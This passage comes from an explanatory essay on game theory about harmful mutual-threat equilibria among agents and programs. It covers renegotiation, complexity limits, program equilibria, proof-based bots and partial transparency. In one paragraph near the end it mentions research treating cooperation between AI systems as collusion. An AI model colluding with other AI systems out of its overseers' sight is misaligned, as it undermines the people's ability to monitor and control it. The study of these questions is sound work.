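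In the punishment round, the offender gets −10 and the punisher gets −2. The punisher does better than the −4 it would get at H,H because the offender has stopped hurting it. With δ = ½, the current round has half the weight in the average payoff and all later rounds together have the other half, which gives the following averages.

| What happens from now on | Player 1's average | Player 2's average |
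|---|---|---|
| Both play H in every round | −4 | −4 |
| Player 2 punishes player 1 once, then both play H | −7 | −3 |
| Player 1 punishes player 2 once, then both play H | −3 | −7 |

No row is better for both players than another. If player 1 has departed and asks for forgiveness, player 2 would lose 1 on average by agreeing.

The threats are also credible. A player who leaves H,H gains 1 but then gets −10 instead of −4 in the next round, so it stays if 1 ≤ 6δ. Doing nothing is a best reply to D for the offender. The punisher could gain 2 by doing nothing, but would then get −10 instead of −4 in the next round, so it punishes if 2 ≤ 6δ. H,H therefore passes the weak test whenever δ is at least 1/3.

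Farrell and Maskin give a general condition for patient players. A pair of payoffs passes the weak test if, for each player, some combination of actions holds that player strictly below its payoff in the pair, even when it replies as well as it can, and gives the other player at least its own payoff in the pair. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, found a counterexample to one step in the proof and proved the result under slightly stronger conditions. The thresholds for H,H above don't depend on the theorem, because they come directly from the payoffs.

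The condition allows outcomes much worse than H,H. If the players devastate each other in two rounds out of three, they average −8, so a punisher who gets −2 is 6 better off. The more the players suffer under an arrangement, the more a punisher may gain by interrupting it. Passing the weak test is therefore not evidence that an arrangement is good for the players.

The strong test does remove all these outcomes. As *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) notes, repeating a Nash equilibrium of the one-round game always passes the weak test, because it has only one continuation and no punishments. Doing nothing forever repeats such an equilibrium and gives both players 0. Any continuation in which the players sometimes do something else is worse for both, because both players' payoffs are negative in every other cell of the harm game's table. The only strongly renegotiation-proof equilibrium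 is therefore to do nothing after every history.

This result doesn't require players to give up useful threats in other games. Under the strong test, patient players can still sustain mutual cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Farrell and Maskin also consider the extreme view that the past should never affect what players do, which would end mutual blackmail but would also rule out this cooperation.

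The strong test has problems in some other games. In one of Farrell and Maskin's examples, where two firms compete on price, no equilibrium passes the test if the players are patient. Farrell and Maskin also suggest that the test may be too strict, because it can reject an equilibrium in favour of another that isn't itself believable. The harm game avoids both problems, because an equilibrium that passes exists and players who prefer doing nothing forever need no threats to sustain it.

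### Whether the agents can talk and will agree

Both tests assume that agents can discuss what to do next and will accept an improvement when one is available. Two agents who can't communicate may be unable to leave H,H even though each knows that both want to. The tests describe only the result of a successful negotiation, not how the agents reach it.

Letting the players send messages isn't enough to solve this. Safronov and Strulovici (2014), in *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, point out that players may treat every proposal as empty talk. Any equilibrium of the original game then has a counterpart in which the players send messages but ignore the ones they receive. If both players expect a proposal of peace to change nothing, each is right to keep playing H after hearing one.

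A listener at H,H might even have a reason to be suspicious. If player 1 proposes peace and player 2 believes it, player 1 could play H once more and then punish player 2 for having stopped. Player 1 would get −1, then −2, then −4 in every later round. With δ at ½, this averages −2, which is better than staying at H,H but worse than the 0 from real peace. A proposer who expected peace to last would therefore have no reason to cheat.

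Players can also punish someone for proposing a better arrangement. Safronov and Strulovici (2018), in *Contestable Norms*, describe two coworkers, Ann and Bob, who each get 0.5 from an uncooperative arrangement. Ann could propose one that gives them each 1. But suppose everyone understands that if Bob refuses, he will get 2 and Ann will get 0. Bob would then refuse, so Ann never makes the proposal. People who suggest abandoning a harmful tradition may similarly lose their status or freedom, while those who defend it gain. Footbinding in China survived several attempted bans over the centuries before it ended in the early twentieth century.

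Such rewards for refusal let players keep up a punishment that hurts both of them, so Safronov and Strulovici think that even the weak test sometimes excludes too much. But Bob will refuse a proposal only if he can get more than it offers. If one outcome is best for everybody, nobody can reward him for rejecting it.

In the harm game, both players' favourite outcome is doing nothing forever, since neither can ever get more than 0. Safronov and Strulovici model negotiation by occasionally giving one player a chance to make a proposal after a round, and they assume that the players carry out any proposal the other accepts. A player at H,H who gets this chance can propose doing nothing forever, and the other can't do better by refusing. If the chance arises after 10% of rounds, the players will hurt each other for ten rounds on average and then stop. In general, when both players have the same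 favourite outcome, Safronov and Strulovici find that only that outcome remains possible once chances to negotiate are frequent enough.

Other ways of modelling renegotiation give the same result in this game. Farrell and Maskin describe an approach by DeMarzo in which any player can later insist on returning to the original rule, but nobody would insist on returning to H,H from N,N. In Asheim's approach, a player may pretend to accept a new agreement to cheat on it and then restore the old rule without being punished. That can deter renegotiation when a player would gain by cheating, but nobody gains by cheating on an agreement to do nothing.

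The reply is much weaker if the players also have something to divide. Safronov and Strulovici show that letting players pay each other can make bad arrangements easier to sustain, because money can reward a player for refusing a better one. Suppose the players in the harm game can make payments, and a player whose proposal of peace is refused must pay the other 5 in every later round while both do nothing. The player who refuses then gets 5 instead of 0. The proposer gets −5, which is worse than the −4 it would have got by staying silent. The proposer would still make the payments if refusing to do so led to D. Two patient players could therefore remain at H,H even though they can talk, understand each other perfectly and carry out whatever they agree.

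Negotiation also has to happen before the punishment, while the agents can still change what they will do. Programs that compare texts leave no time for this, so the people who wrote them can't agree to call off the punishment.

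## Limiting computation

Threats require some computation because an agent has to read or remember what another agent did and keep a punishment ready. It may also first have to work out which punishment to threaten. A limit could apply to how long a policy runs, how complicated it is, or how much an agent calculates before choosing it, and these limits have very different effects.

### Running time

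A cap on running time does not by itself stop the program that hurts exact copies of itself and devastates any other program. That program only compares its own text with the other program's, which takes at most 200 character comparisons if its text is 200 characters long. Any cap that lets programs read each other therefore lets this one run. A cap too low for programs to read each other would end the blackmail, but also conditional cooperation between programs.

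Intermediate caps on computation remove the wrong programs. A program that simulates its opponent, or searches for a proof of what the opponent will do, takes much longer to run than one that compares texts, but it can recognise a peaceful opponent whose text is written differently. Tightening the cap removes these flexible programs first and leaves the ones that compare texts, which treat an opponent as hostile if its text has even one extra space.

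Computing time might also matter earlier, when the players have to find a punishment. *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Borgs et al., 2010) showed that no efficient method can find an equilibrium in every endlessly repeated game with three or more players, unless a class of problems widely believed to be hard turns out to be easy. *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2014) replied that approximate equilibria become easy to find if the players themselves have limited computing power, can remember earlier rounds and can use standard encryption. The punishers can then coordinate in coded messages that their victim can't decipher in time, so limiting everyone's computation helps the punishers. The harm game and the thermostat example need no search, because the harshest action is plainly D in the first and 100 degrees in the second.

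### Players who prefer simpler policies

A limit on complexity looks more promising. In *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Rubinstein, 1986), each player chooses a *finite automaton* to play an endlessly repeated game. An automaton has a fixed number of states. Each state prescribes an action, and the other player's action determines which state comes next. Players want the highest average payoff, and if two automata earn the same average, they prefer the one with fewer states.

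In the repeated harm game, an automaton needs two states to make the usual threat. It plays H in its hurting state and stays there as long as the other player plays H. If the other player plays anything else, it moves to its punishing state and plays D forever. If both players choose this automaton, they both play H in every round, and neither automaton enters the punishing state. Either player can therefore delete that state, still get −4 and save the fee for it. The other player then faces an automaton that always plays H, so they switch to N and get −3. Without threats, both players end up doing nothing.

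A preference for simplicity therefore gives each player a small reason to drop its threat, which is enough to break the equilibrium. Rubinstein compares this to how social institutions and human abilities degenerate when people don't use them regularly.

The player who drops its threat also gains when the other player stops hurting it, as its payoff rises from −4 to −1. *Bounded rationality, strategy simplification, and equilibrium* proposes a more cautious simplification, in which a player keeps a state if deleting it would lead the other player to deviate. This caution makes sense in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the other player's deviation is harmful, but in the harm game it would preserve a threat that the player would be better off without.

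### Shows of force

A punishing state can survive if the players have some other use for it. Suppose both automata play D in the first round and H from then on. If a player departs from H,H, the other's automaton returns to its opening state and stays there until the player who departed has played D as well. A one-state automaton that always played H would never get the other automaton out of its opening state and would average −11. A player therefore needs both states to average −4, which is the best either player can do. If the players choose their automata once and for all, this is an equilibrium, and a single round of D is enough to set up the blackmail.

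Rubinstein also required that no player should want to replace its automaton at any later stage of play. After the first round, neither player expects to use the state for D again, so each deletes it and the threat disappears. An opening show of force therefore works only if later versions of the players can't revise the policy.

Rubinstein and Abreu (1988), in *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, studied ordinary Nash equilibria, which allow an opening show of force. In symmetric games with two actions, they found that all equilibrium payoffs lie on either the main diagonal of the payoff table, where the players act alike, or the other diagonal, where they act differently. This excludes many outcomes that the folk theorem allows, but payoffs on the main diagonal are always attainable. The harm game has three actions, so their result doesn't cover it,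 but H,H remains attainable there in the same way.

To meet Rubinstein's stricter requirement, the players would have to keep repeating the show of force so that nobody could ever delete the state for D. Suppose they repeatedly play D once and then H nine times, returning to D early if anyone refuses to play H. They average −4.8. This arrangement fails in the tenth round because a player who does nothing then gains 1, and the only punishment is a round of D that was due anyway. That player's average rises to −4.7.

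The threat works if the players rest (N) before each show of force (D). If they repeat a cycle of D once, H eight times and N once, they average −4.4 per round. A player who does nothing in the last round of H goes straight to D and misses the round of rest. If it does this every time, its cycle lasts nine rounds and totals −43, an average of −4.78. Refusing earlier is even worse. Nobody has to enforce the round of rest, because N is the best reply to N.

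| Repeated pattern in the harm game | Average payoff | Survives the stricter requirement? |
|---|---|---|
| H,H in every round, with D in reserve | −4 | No, the state for D is never used |
| D,D once, then H,H nine times | −4.8 | No, the last H can't be enforced |
| D,D once, H,H eight times, N,N once | −4.4 | Yes |
| D,D once, then N,N once | −6 | Yes |
| H,H once, then N,N once | −2 | Yes |

In the last two patterns, a player who refuses to do harm has to repeat the harmful round until it complies. In the D,D and N,N pattern, refusing yields −10 each time, while complying yields −12 and then a round at 0. In the H,H and N,N pattern, which doesn't involve D, refusing yields −3 in every round, which is worse than the average of −2 from complying.

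The same requirement restricts cooperation much more. Rubinstein proved that it rules out steady mutual cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In Farrell and Maskin's version, where mutual cooperation gives each player 2, the most that both players can get is 1 each, by taking turns exploiting each other.

The two games differ in which rounds need a threat. Players can't enforce the round just before the worst point of a cycle, because their harshest punishment for a deviator is to move to that point, which comes next anyway. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that round is one of mutual cooperation, which needs enforcement. In the harm game, players may simply do nothing in that round, so no threat is needed. A preference for simpler automata can therefore destroy a beneficial arrangement while leaving harmful ones in place.

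### How much depends on the measure of complexity

Rubinstein's players would never accept a lower average payoff to save a state. If each state instead lowered a player's payoff by a fixed amount per round, even a small penalty would break the long cycle. A player could replace its ten states with two by playing D once and then H until it sees the other player rest. It would miss its own rest and average −4.5 instead of −4.4, so it would switch if the penalty per state were more than 0.0125. Alternating between D,D and N,N withstands a much larger penalty. The best one-state reply is to play D in every round, which averages −7 instead of −6, so the pattern survives any penalty below 1. A penalty on states therefore removes elaborate blackmail more easily than simple blackmail, even when the simple kind does more harm.

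Counting states also leaves out the complexity of the transitions between them. Rubinstein acknowledges that the measure is naive and that another could include this complexity. In the harm game, an automaton that runs through D, eight rounds of H, and N regardless of what the other player does has as many states as one that punishes refusals, but its transitions are simpler. If players also preferred simpler transitions, they would stop reacting to refusals that never happen, and either player could then switch to N without being punished.

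Randomising can undo the effect of complexity costs. In *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, Hernández and Solan (2014) found that if memory is costly and players can randomise among automata, the equilibrium payoffs are again all those the folk theorem allows, including −4 each in the harm game.

A hard cap on the number of states is no better. *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* considers two-player games with a known number of rounds and a cap for each player. As the number of rounds grows, the equilibrium payoffs approach the full folk-theorem set, provided that both caps are at least the number of rounds and one grows more slowly than exponentially. This can justify cooperation in a finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but the full set for the harm game again includes the payoffs from H,H.

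### Simplifying a program that others can read

An automaton reacts only to actions, so its owner can delete an unused state without the other player noticing. In a program game, the deletion is visible. The program that compares texts contains an unused instruction to devastate. A player who liked short programs would want to delete that instruction, but doing so would change the text and trigger D.

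A tie-breaking preference for simplicity has no effect here because the matching text yields −4 and every other text yields −10 or less. A player would give up the matching text only if the saving in complexity were worth more than 6, the difference between −4 and the −10 it would get from a program that always does nothing. The instruction to devastate is never carried out, but the program must still contain it because the other program checks for the matching text every time.

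A cap on program length can't separate harmful programs from peaceful ones either. The peaceful program "If your text equals mine, do nothing; otherwise devastate" has the same structure as the harmful one and almost the same length. A cap low enough to exclude the harmful program would also exclude the peaceful one, along with similar programs that sustain cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

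### Staying predictable

An agent can also limit its own computing so that others can predict it. Vanessa Kosoy and Abram Demski discussed this in the comments on *Formalising decision theory is hard* (Finnveden, 2019). They considered a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor has less computing power than the agent. In the original problem, a predictor puts a large prize in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave a smaller prize in an open one.

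Kosoy treats this as a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In terms of the money game, the predictor gives $3 if it expects the agent to give, and takes $1 if it expects the agent to take. It sees the agent's internal state at the start of each round and knows the rest of the agent's code, so it can try to simulate the agent. The simulation works as long as the agent doesn't run any program that requires more computation than the predictor can perform. If the simulation fails, the predictor might take.

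The agent learns from experience which rules guarantee a good payoff. One is "if I run no programs that need a lot of computation and I give, the predictor also gives". This rule guarantees $3 a round, even though it describes the predictor only partially. If the agent can't exploit the predictor, it can't do better than that, so Kosoy concludes that it will learn to give. It skips calculations it could easily perform because they would make it unpredictable. To learn this, it must be able to consider that merely running a program might affect how others treat it.

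The same process can teach an agent to submit to a threat. Suppose a predictor in the harm game plays H if it expects H, and D if it expects anything else or its simulation fails. The agent can learn that it gets −4 if it stays predictable and plays H, and at most −10 otherwise. It will then settle on hurting the predictor. Predictability makes conditional policies possible, including ones that punish peace instead of rewarding cooperation.

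The outcome can depend on what the predictor does when its simulation fails. Suppose it then plays D with probability r and H otherwise. An agent that makes itself unreadable and does nothing gets −3 − 7r on average, which is better than −4 if r is less than 1/7. An agent with more computing power could therefore benefit from making itself unreadable if the predictor rarely plays D against unreadable agents, but not if it usually does.

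Demski and Kosoy disagreed about how much a weak predictor should matter. Demski suggested that an agent could decide early in its deliberation, when a slower predictor could still follow its reasoning, and could learn when to do this by practising on smaller problems. Kosoy questioned whether a much weaker predictor could be reliable from the first round, since the agent could work out the prediction and do the opposite. Demski replied that the agent could do that but had no reason to.

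Kosoy illustrated where the idea of a weak predictor can lead with a program that always defects and carries the comment "I am defecting only because I know you will defect." Nothing the other player does can change that program's action, so trying to satisfy it is pointless. The same is true of a program in the harm game that always plays D and has a comment describing this as punishment for disobedience. An agent has reason to give in only if the threatener can tell whether the agent has given in.

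### Cut-offs on thinking and commitment

Another option is for an agent to fix its policy after a set amount of thinking. Demski describes a rule in which a slowly growing function f(n) determines how long the agent thinks before choosing its policy for day n. If f(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n, the agent thinks for about 10 steps before choosing its policy for day 1,000 and about 20 steps for day 1,000,000. A slower-growing function makes the agent more updateless, so it can take better account of how others respond to its policy, but the agent also takes longer to start choosing good policies.

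Demski worries that this theory of rationality depends on an arbitrary choice of function. A function that grows too slowly leaves the agent worse off, so agents can't simply agree that slower is better. Demski thinks choosing a rule for commitments raises a similar problem, and would prefer to judge such rules by whether they help limit the agent's *regret*, the amount by which it falls short of what a better policy would have earned.

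A strict cut-off on computation could stop two agents from discovering threats. If both players in the harm game fixed their policies before working out anything about each other, neither could respond to a threat, and both would do nothing. The same cut-off would leave two players of the money game taking from each other. It also wouldn't help agents that begin with a harmful convention. In the choice between peaceful and hurtful texts, an agent that starts out more than 60% confident that it will meet the hurtful one needs very little thought to submit it too.

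A cut-off can also apply to the commitment itself. Kosoy's proposed expiry dates can remove the threat from the two-stage harm game, but they are much less effective in a repeated game, where a threat needs to outlast the offence by only one round. If the players' commitments bind them for 1,000 rounds, they can stay at H,H for 999 of those rounds.

Demski suggested avoiding a fixed expiry date by using *ordinals*, which extend the whole numbers beyond infinity. An agent names an ordinal when it makes a commitment and has to name a smaller one at every step until none is left. Any descending sequence of ordinals is finite, so the commitment must end. But an agent that starts with the first infinite ordinal can wait until the next step to decide whether ten steps will remain or a million, so the method doesn't limit how much harm the agents do before the commitment ends.

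Kosoy was fairly confident of being able to prove that sufficiently patient players must cooperate in every *thermodynamic equilibrium* of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where each policy responds only to the other player's last action. In such an equilibrium, players choose their policies with some randomness, favouring those that earn more, and the randomness gradually shrinks. Kosoy also offered a "bold conjecture", without a proof, that no thermodynamic equilibrium is Pareto-dominated in a wide range of repeated games if the players use finite-state policies, perhaps excluding policies that can change a player's behaviour forever. If the conjecture is true and covers the harm game, it would rule out steady H,H as well as the cycles of harm and rest.

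## Limiting what a policy may condition on

The program that keeps two players at H,H is short and runs quickly, so limits on computation rarely exclude it. Restricting what a policy may react to, or how harshly it may react, is a more direct remedy. One could forbid policies from imposing punishments worse than the default outcome, let them respond to another program's behaviour but not to its text, or hide part of each policy from the other agents.

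### Punishing no further than the default

Suppose the default outcome d is a Nash equilibrium among actions, and every policy must obey one rule: if another agent's policy is to play its default action whatever happens, play your own default action too. Agent i can then always choose the policy "play dᵢ whatever happens". The others must reply with their default actions, so agent i gets uᵢ(d). If a set of policies p is an equilibrium, no agent can gain by switching to this policy, and therefore

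uᵢ(p) ≥ uᵢ(d) for every agent i.

Mutually harmful blackmail leaves every agent worse off than in the default outcome, so the rule makes it impossible in any game. The rule also protects a single victim. The baron could no longer get his 10, because he would have to keep silent if the countess never paid.

In the harm game, every outcome except N,N leaves both players below 0, so only N,N remains. The players may still use D against someone who hurts them, because the rule only protects players who do nothing.

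Cooperation also remains possible. Players can reach any outcome that is at least as good as the default for everyone by submitting programs that produce it if all the program texts match and play the default otherwise. Someone who submits a different program faces the others' default actions. Because the default is a Nash equilibrium, the best reply to those actions yields only the default payoff. Two players of the money game can therefore secure $3 each by threatening to take, without any harsher threat.

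James Friedman's *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (1971) uses the same punishment in repeated games. After a departure, the players return permanently to a Nash equilibrium of the one-round game. The threat is credible because everyone is then playing a best reply in every round. Patient players can use it to sustain any feasible payoffs that are better for all of them than that equilibrium. It can't sustain H,H in the repeated harm game, because a player who departed would get −3 once and then 0 in every later round, instead of −4 in every round. In the thermostat example, turning down one dial would likewise send all the others to 30 in the next round.

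But the rule can't improve a bad default. In the money game, two players may still take from each other forever. They may also alternate between giving and taking, which pays them less than steady giving but more than the default. If players instead choose between peaceful and hurtful texts, and by default both choose hurtful ones, the rule doesn't protect anyone from that outcome.

When a game has several Nash equilibria, somebody also has to choose one as the default, and the choice can decide who wins. In one equilibrium of the game of chicken, the first driver swerves and gets −1, while the second goes straight and gets 1. If that is the default, the second driver is guaranteed 1 and would reject an agreement that both swerve, which would give each driver 0. A fairer default is the equilibrium in which each driver independently goes straight with 10% probability. Each then expects −0.1,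 so both would accept an agreement to swerve.

The rule also blocks some arrangements that need harsher punishment. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* describes a game in which players 2 and 3 can each keep 8 or give 3 to each player, including themselves. Player 1 can do nothing or move 3 from one of them to the other. If player 1 does nothing and both others keep their money, the payoffs are 0, 8 and 8. If both give instead, everyone gets 6, and the total rises from 16 to 18.

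Giving is stable if player 1 takes 3 from whoever stops first and the remaining giver stops as well. The player who stopped gains 5 by keeping the money, but loses 3 to player 1's punishment and 3 because the other no longer gives. Under the default rule, players 2 and 3 can each insist on 8, so this arrangement fails. Player 1 would see this as a loss, but the other two might see it as protection from a tax. The rule has to name one default, because if agents could fall back on any Nash equilibrium, player 1 could still make the threat. Moving money doesn't affect player 1's own payoff, so taking 3 from player 2 while the others keep their money is also a Nash equilibrium.

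The limit also prevents some impatient players from sustaining cooperation. In the repeated money game, a player who takes instead of giving gains $1 once and then gets $1 a round instead of $3, so the threat to take works only if δ is at least 1/3. If the players could also threaten to play D, the offender's best reply would yield 1 − 10 = −9 a round, and cooperation would last for any δ of at least 1/13.

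### Responding to behaviour but not to text

The program that compares texts devastates an opponent even if the only difference is an extra space. Many researchers would prefer programs that treat two opponents alike if they act alike. In the interview with Oesterheld, Filan connects this preference with a problem in decision theory: you can make any way of deciding look bad by imagining somebody who finds out how you decide, punches you if you use that method and otherwise gives you $1 million. A player who gets D for having the wrong text is in much the same position as the person who gets punched. Oesterheld thinks most people agree that a fair test should depend on what you choose, though he doubts that this condition is enough.

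The simplest policies of this kind respond only to the other player's action. Bastianello and Ismail proved that in a two-player game, such policies can sustain any combination of actions that gives both players at least what each can guarantee itself. In the harm game, a player can guarantee itself −10 by doing nothing, so six of the nine outcomes qualify, including H,H and the outcome in which one player does nothing while the other devastates it. With four or more players, every combination of actions can be an equilibrium under their assumption that conflicting policies give everyone the worst payoff. No player can then resolve a conflict alone, so each avoids causing one.

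A program can instead find out what its opponent does by running the opponent's program. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2019) proposes a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates with a small probability ε and otherwise runs the opponent's program and copies its action. If both players submit this program, each run starts another with probability 1 − ε, so the chain ends after 1/ε runs on average, or 100 if ε is 1%. The last program in the chain cooperates and all the others copy it, so both players cooperate. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move.

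The method turns strategies for repeated games into programs for games played once, and Oesterheld proved that the programs inherit properties of those strategies. Harmful strategies can be converted too. Consider a program for the harm game that plays H with probability ε and otherwise runs its opponent, answering H with H and anything else with D. Two copies always play H. A player who does nothing instead meets H with probability ε and D otherwise, for an average of

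−3ε − 10(1 − ε) = −10 + 7ε.

This is worse than −4 unless ε is more than 6/7. In the repeated harm game, players stayed at H,H if δ was at least 1/7, which is the same threshold with δ in place of 1 − ε.

Ignoring the text makes this blackmail easier to end. As with threats that respond only to actions, either player can switch to "always hurt" without losing anything, and the other is then free to do nothing.

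However, a program can restore much of the lost strength by testing its opponent in situations that never arise. Suppose it follows two steps:

1. Run the other program against one that always does nothing. If the result is not D, play D.
2. Otherwise, play H with probability ε, or run the other program against this one and answer H with H and anything else with D.

A copy of this program passes the test because it plays D against a program that always does nothing, so two copies play H. "Always hurt" fails the test and gets −11. Each player must now be prepared to play D against a program that always does nothing, even though neither has read the other's program text. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* counts such programs as simulation-based, since they may run an opponent against other simulation-based programs as well as against themselves.

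The test covers only the case it runs. A player could submit a program that devastates opponents who are peaceful towards a passive program, and otherwise plays H. This program would pass, and an opponent who also passed could then not act against it without being punished. More tests would catch more of these changes, while comparing the programs' texts catches all of them. To remove the tests altogether, one would have to let policies condition only on what the other program does in the actual encounter.

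Simulation also has trouble with larger groups. If each program runs two others, which each run two more, the number of runs can grow without end. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* solves this by having each program draw a random number of rounds. The program then simulates the others as if they were in earlier rounds, by passing them only the later part of its random sequence. It can react to the whole simulated history, as a player of a repeated game would.

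If all the programs can read the same random numbers, they can sustain any feasible payoffs that give every player strictly more than their punishment level. Without shared random numbers, this isn't true in general, but it is true when each player's payoff is a sum of separate effects, one for each player's action, as it is in the harm game. So with or without shared random numbers, simulation can sustain both H,H and the average payoff of −8 each that results when both players toss a coin to choose between H and D.

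Without shared random numbers, simulation can't sustain some good outcomes. In one example, three pirates have 30 gold pieces and get 10 each if they all cooperate. A pirate can also run off with 14, or hire a lawyer, and two pirates who hire lawyers can enforce a split of 9 each. Programs that compare texts could keep all three cooperating. But if programs can only simulate each other, a pirate who runs off three-quarters of the time, using random numbers that make all its simulated copies agree, escapes detection often enough to average at least 10.66. The other two detect the theft independently, so they often fail to respond together. Forbidding programs to read text would therefore end the pirates' cooperation while still leaving two players of the harm game at H,H.

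### Programs that look for proofs

A program can also reason about its opponent without running it. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues studied a program called FairBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). FairBot cooperates if it can prove, in a standard formal system for arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If the system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot.

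It is less obvious what two FairBots do, since each seems to be waiting for the other. They cooperate because of Löb's theorem. Write □P for "P has a proof". The theorem states that if the system can prove □P → P, it can prove P. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates and B the statement that the second does. By the way the programs work, □A → B and □B → A. A proof of "A and B" would contain proofs of both, so

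□(A and B) → (A and B).

By Löb's theorem, the system proves "A and B". Both programs find a proof and cooperate.

The theorem's proof isn't circular, though the theorem can look like a circular argument. The proof uses a self-referential sentence Ψ, defined as "if Ψ has a proof, then P".

1. Suppose Ψ has a proof. The system can then prove that Ψ has a proof, and by combining this with Ψ it can prove P.
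2. By assumption, P is true if it has a proof. So if Ψ has a proof, P is true.
3. That is exactly what Ψ states, so the first two steps prove Ψ.
4. Since Ψ now has a proof, P follows.

FairBots with different texts cooperate, even if they are written in different programming languages or use different formal systems, as long as those systems share enough common ground. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, proved the corresponding result for programs that search only for proofs up to a fixed length, provided the limit is large enough. When they asked about 100 computer science students and faculty members, around 95% wrongly expected the search to fail.

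The same argument works for harm. Critch and colleagues considered a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Two copies with a long enough search defect against each other, even though the program sounds more generous than FairBot. The equivalent in the harm game is a program that hurts the other player if it can prove that the other will hurt it, and otherwise does nothing. Let P be the statement that two such programs hurt each other. If P had a proof, both programs would find it and play H, so □P → P. By Löb's theorem, P is true, and each player gets −4.

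Neither program threatens anything, and the result isn't blackmail. A player who switches to "always do nothing" gets 0, because the other program can't prove that it will be hurt. The harm becomes stable if the programs instead hurt when they can prove that the other will hurt, and devastate otherwise. They are then FairBots with H in place of cooperation and D in place of defection. Two of them still play H, but a player who switches to doing nothing now gets −10.

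The self-fulfilling outcome depends on which action the programs take when they find a proof. If each program does nothing when it can prove that the other does nothing, and devastates otherwise, the outcome is N,N by the same reasoning. Requiring proofs therefore favors neither peaceful nor harmful arrangements. It also excludes agents that are hard to reason about, such as large neural networks, because it may be impossible to prove anything useful about them.

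Based on the generous program, Critch and colleagues warn that institutions that cooperate only because they know little about each other might start to defect once they open their records. This could happen if each stands ready to defect as soon as it can predict defection. They recommend that such institutions first change their policies to act on evidence of cooperation instead. Limiting the length of the proof search can also prevent mutual defection. Two generous programs limited to proofs of ten characters would cooperate, because neither could prove even that "always defect" defects. However, Duclaux and colleagues proved that in their formal system, a program that defects unless it finds proof of cooperation always exploits the generous one.

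### Hiding part of the policy

Threats also fail if the other side can't tell whether an agent has complied. Duclaux and colleagues give a general model of this. Each program receives a belief instead of the opponent's program, and the belief assigns a probability to every program the opponent might have submitted. A *transparency map* determines which belief each submitted program produces. If the belief always identifies the opponent's program, the result is an ordinary program game. If the belief is the same whatever the opponent submits, the players are just choosing actions.

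A player has *undetectable deviations* if, whatever program it submits and whatever belief it receives, it can get any action it wants by substituting a program that looks the same to its opponent. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of pure-strategy equilibria in programs are exactly the pure-strategy Nash equilibria of the original game.

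To prove this, suppose a player's equilibrium action isn't a best reply to the other player's action. That player can switch to a program that looks the same but plays the best reply. The other program receives the same belief as before and takes the same action, so the first player gains. This contradicts the assumption that the policies were in equilibrium.

In the harm game, the theorem leaves only N,N. Suppose each player can see only the length of the other's program, and can write a program of any permitted length to play any of the three actions. A player at H,H can then switch to a program of the same length that does nothing, and its opponent cannot detect the change and respond with D. Neither player has to promise anything or give up D.

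The same theorem leaves only mutual taking in the money game. Another result in the same paper shows that any Nash equilibrium of the original game survives under every transparency map, because players can always submit programs that ignore their input. Hiding information can therefore eliminate cooperation that would have improved on a bad equilibrium of the original game, but not that equilibrium itself.

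Most real cases lie between full visibility and none. Duclaux and colleagues studied such cases in a Prisoner's Dilemma with eight programs. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's program that a signal removes, from 0 to 1. Each program cooperated only if it assigned a high enough probability to its opponent being one it would cooperate with. When the required probability was 0.8 and the signal depended on the programs' behaviour, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. With a required probability of 0.5, cooperation appeared at a transparency of 0.14. With a required probability of 1, it appeared only at full transparency.

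These experiments provide little evidence about mutual blackmail. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection is both the default and the harshest punishment available, so no equilibrium can be worse than the default. Duclaux and colleagues studied cooperation as a form of collusion between AI systems, not harmful equilibria. They also leave open whether more transparency always allows more equilibria.

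A simpler calculation suggests that partial visibility may protect agents poorly. Suppose a player who departs from an arrangement is detected with probability t, and nobody is punished by mistake. A player who leaves H,H gets −3 − 7t on average, so the blackmail holds if t is at least 1/7. A player who takes instead of giving in the money game gets 4 − 3t on average, so cooperation holds only if t is at least 1/3. Between about 14% and 33%, only the blackmail holds. These thresholds depend on the invented payoffs, and cooperation could hold at lower visibility if the players enforced it with D. But in general, the harsher the punishment, the less often departures must be detected to deter them.

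### Enforcing a restriction, or accepting it alone

Bastianello and Ismail suggest that players could submit their policies to a computer or a trusted third party. Whoever runs the programs could pass only actions between them, so that they can't read text, and could decide what each program learns about the others. Duclaux and colleagues likewise treat transparency as something a designer controls.

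To check that programs follow the default rule in the harm game, the third party could run each one against "always do nothing" and reject any that reply with anything except N. But a program that can read its opponent's text might recognise the test and reply with N only then, while devastating a copy of the peaceful program with an extra space in it. So the third party would have to hide programs' text from each other as well. In more complex games, it would also have to decide what the default is.

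Without a third party, an agent might have to accept a restriction alone. Suppose it must choose between "always do nothing" and the program that hurts exact copies of itself and devastates everyone else. Its payoff depends on which of the two the other player submits.

| | Other always does nothing | Other submits the hurtful text |
|---|---|---|
| **Always do nothing** | 0 | −10 |
| **Hurtful text** | −2 | −4 |

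If the probability of meeting the hurtful text is x, doing nothing yields −10x and using the hurtful text yields −2 − 2x, so doing nothing is better only if x is below 1/4. Secrecy doesn't help an agent acting alone either. Oesterheld points out that somebody can deploy an AI system without revealing how it works, which prevents program equilibria from arising. But an agent that hides its program still gets −10 if the other side has already committed to devastating anything it can't identify as a copy.

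When the agents have something to divide, each also has a reason to want the rule to apply to everyone but itself. A countess who accepts the rule can still lose 10 to a baron who hasn't. In the harm game, no agent gains by being the only one to reject the rule, so agents who have all accepted it have no reason to abandon it.

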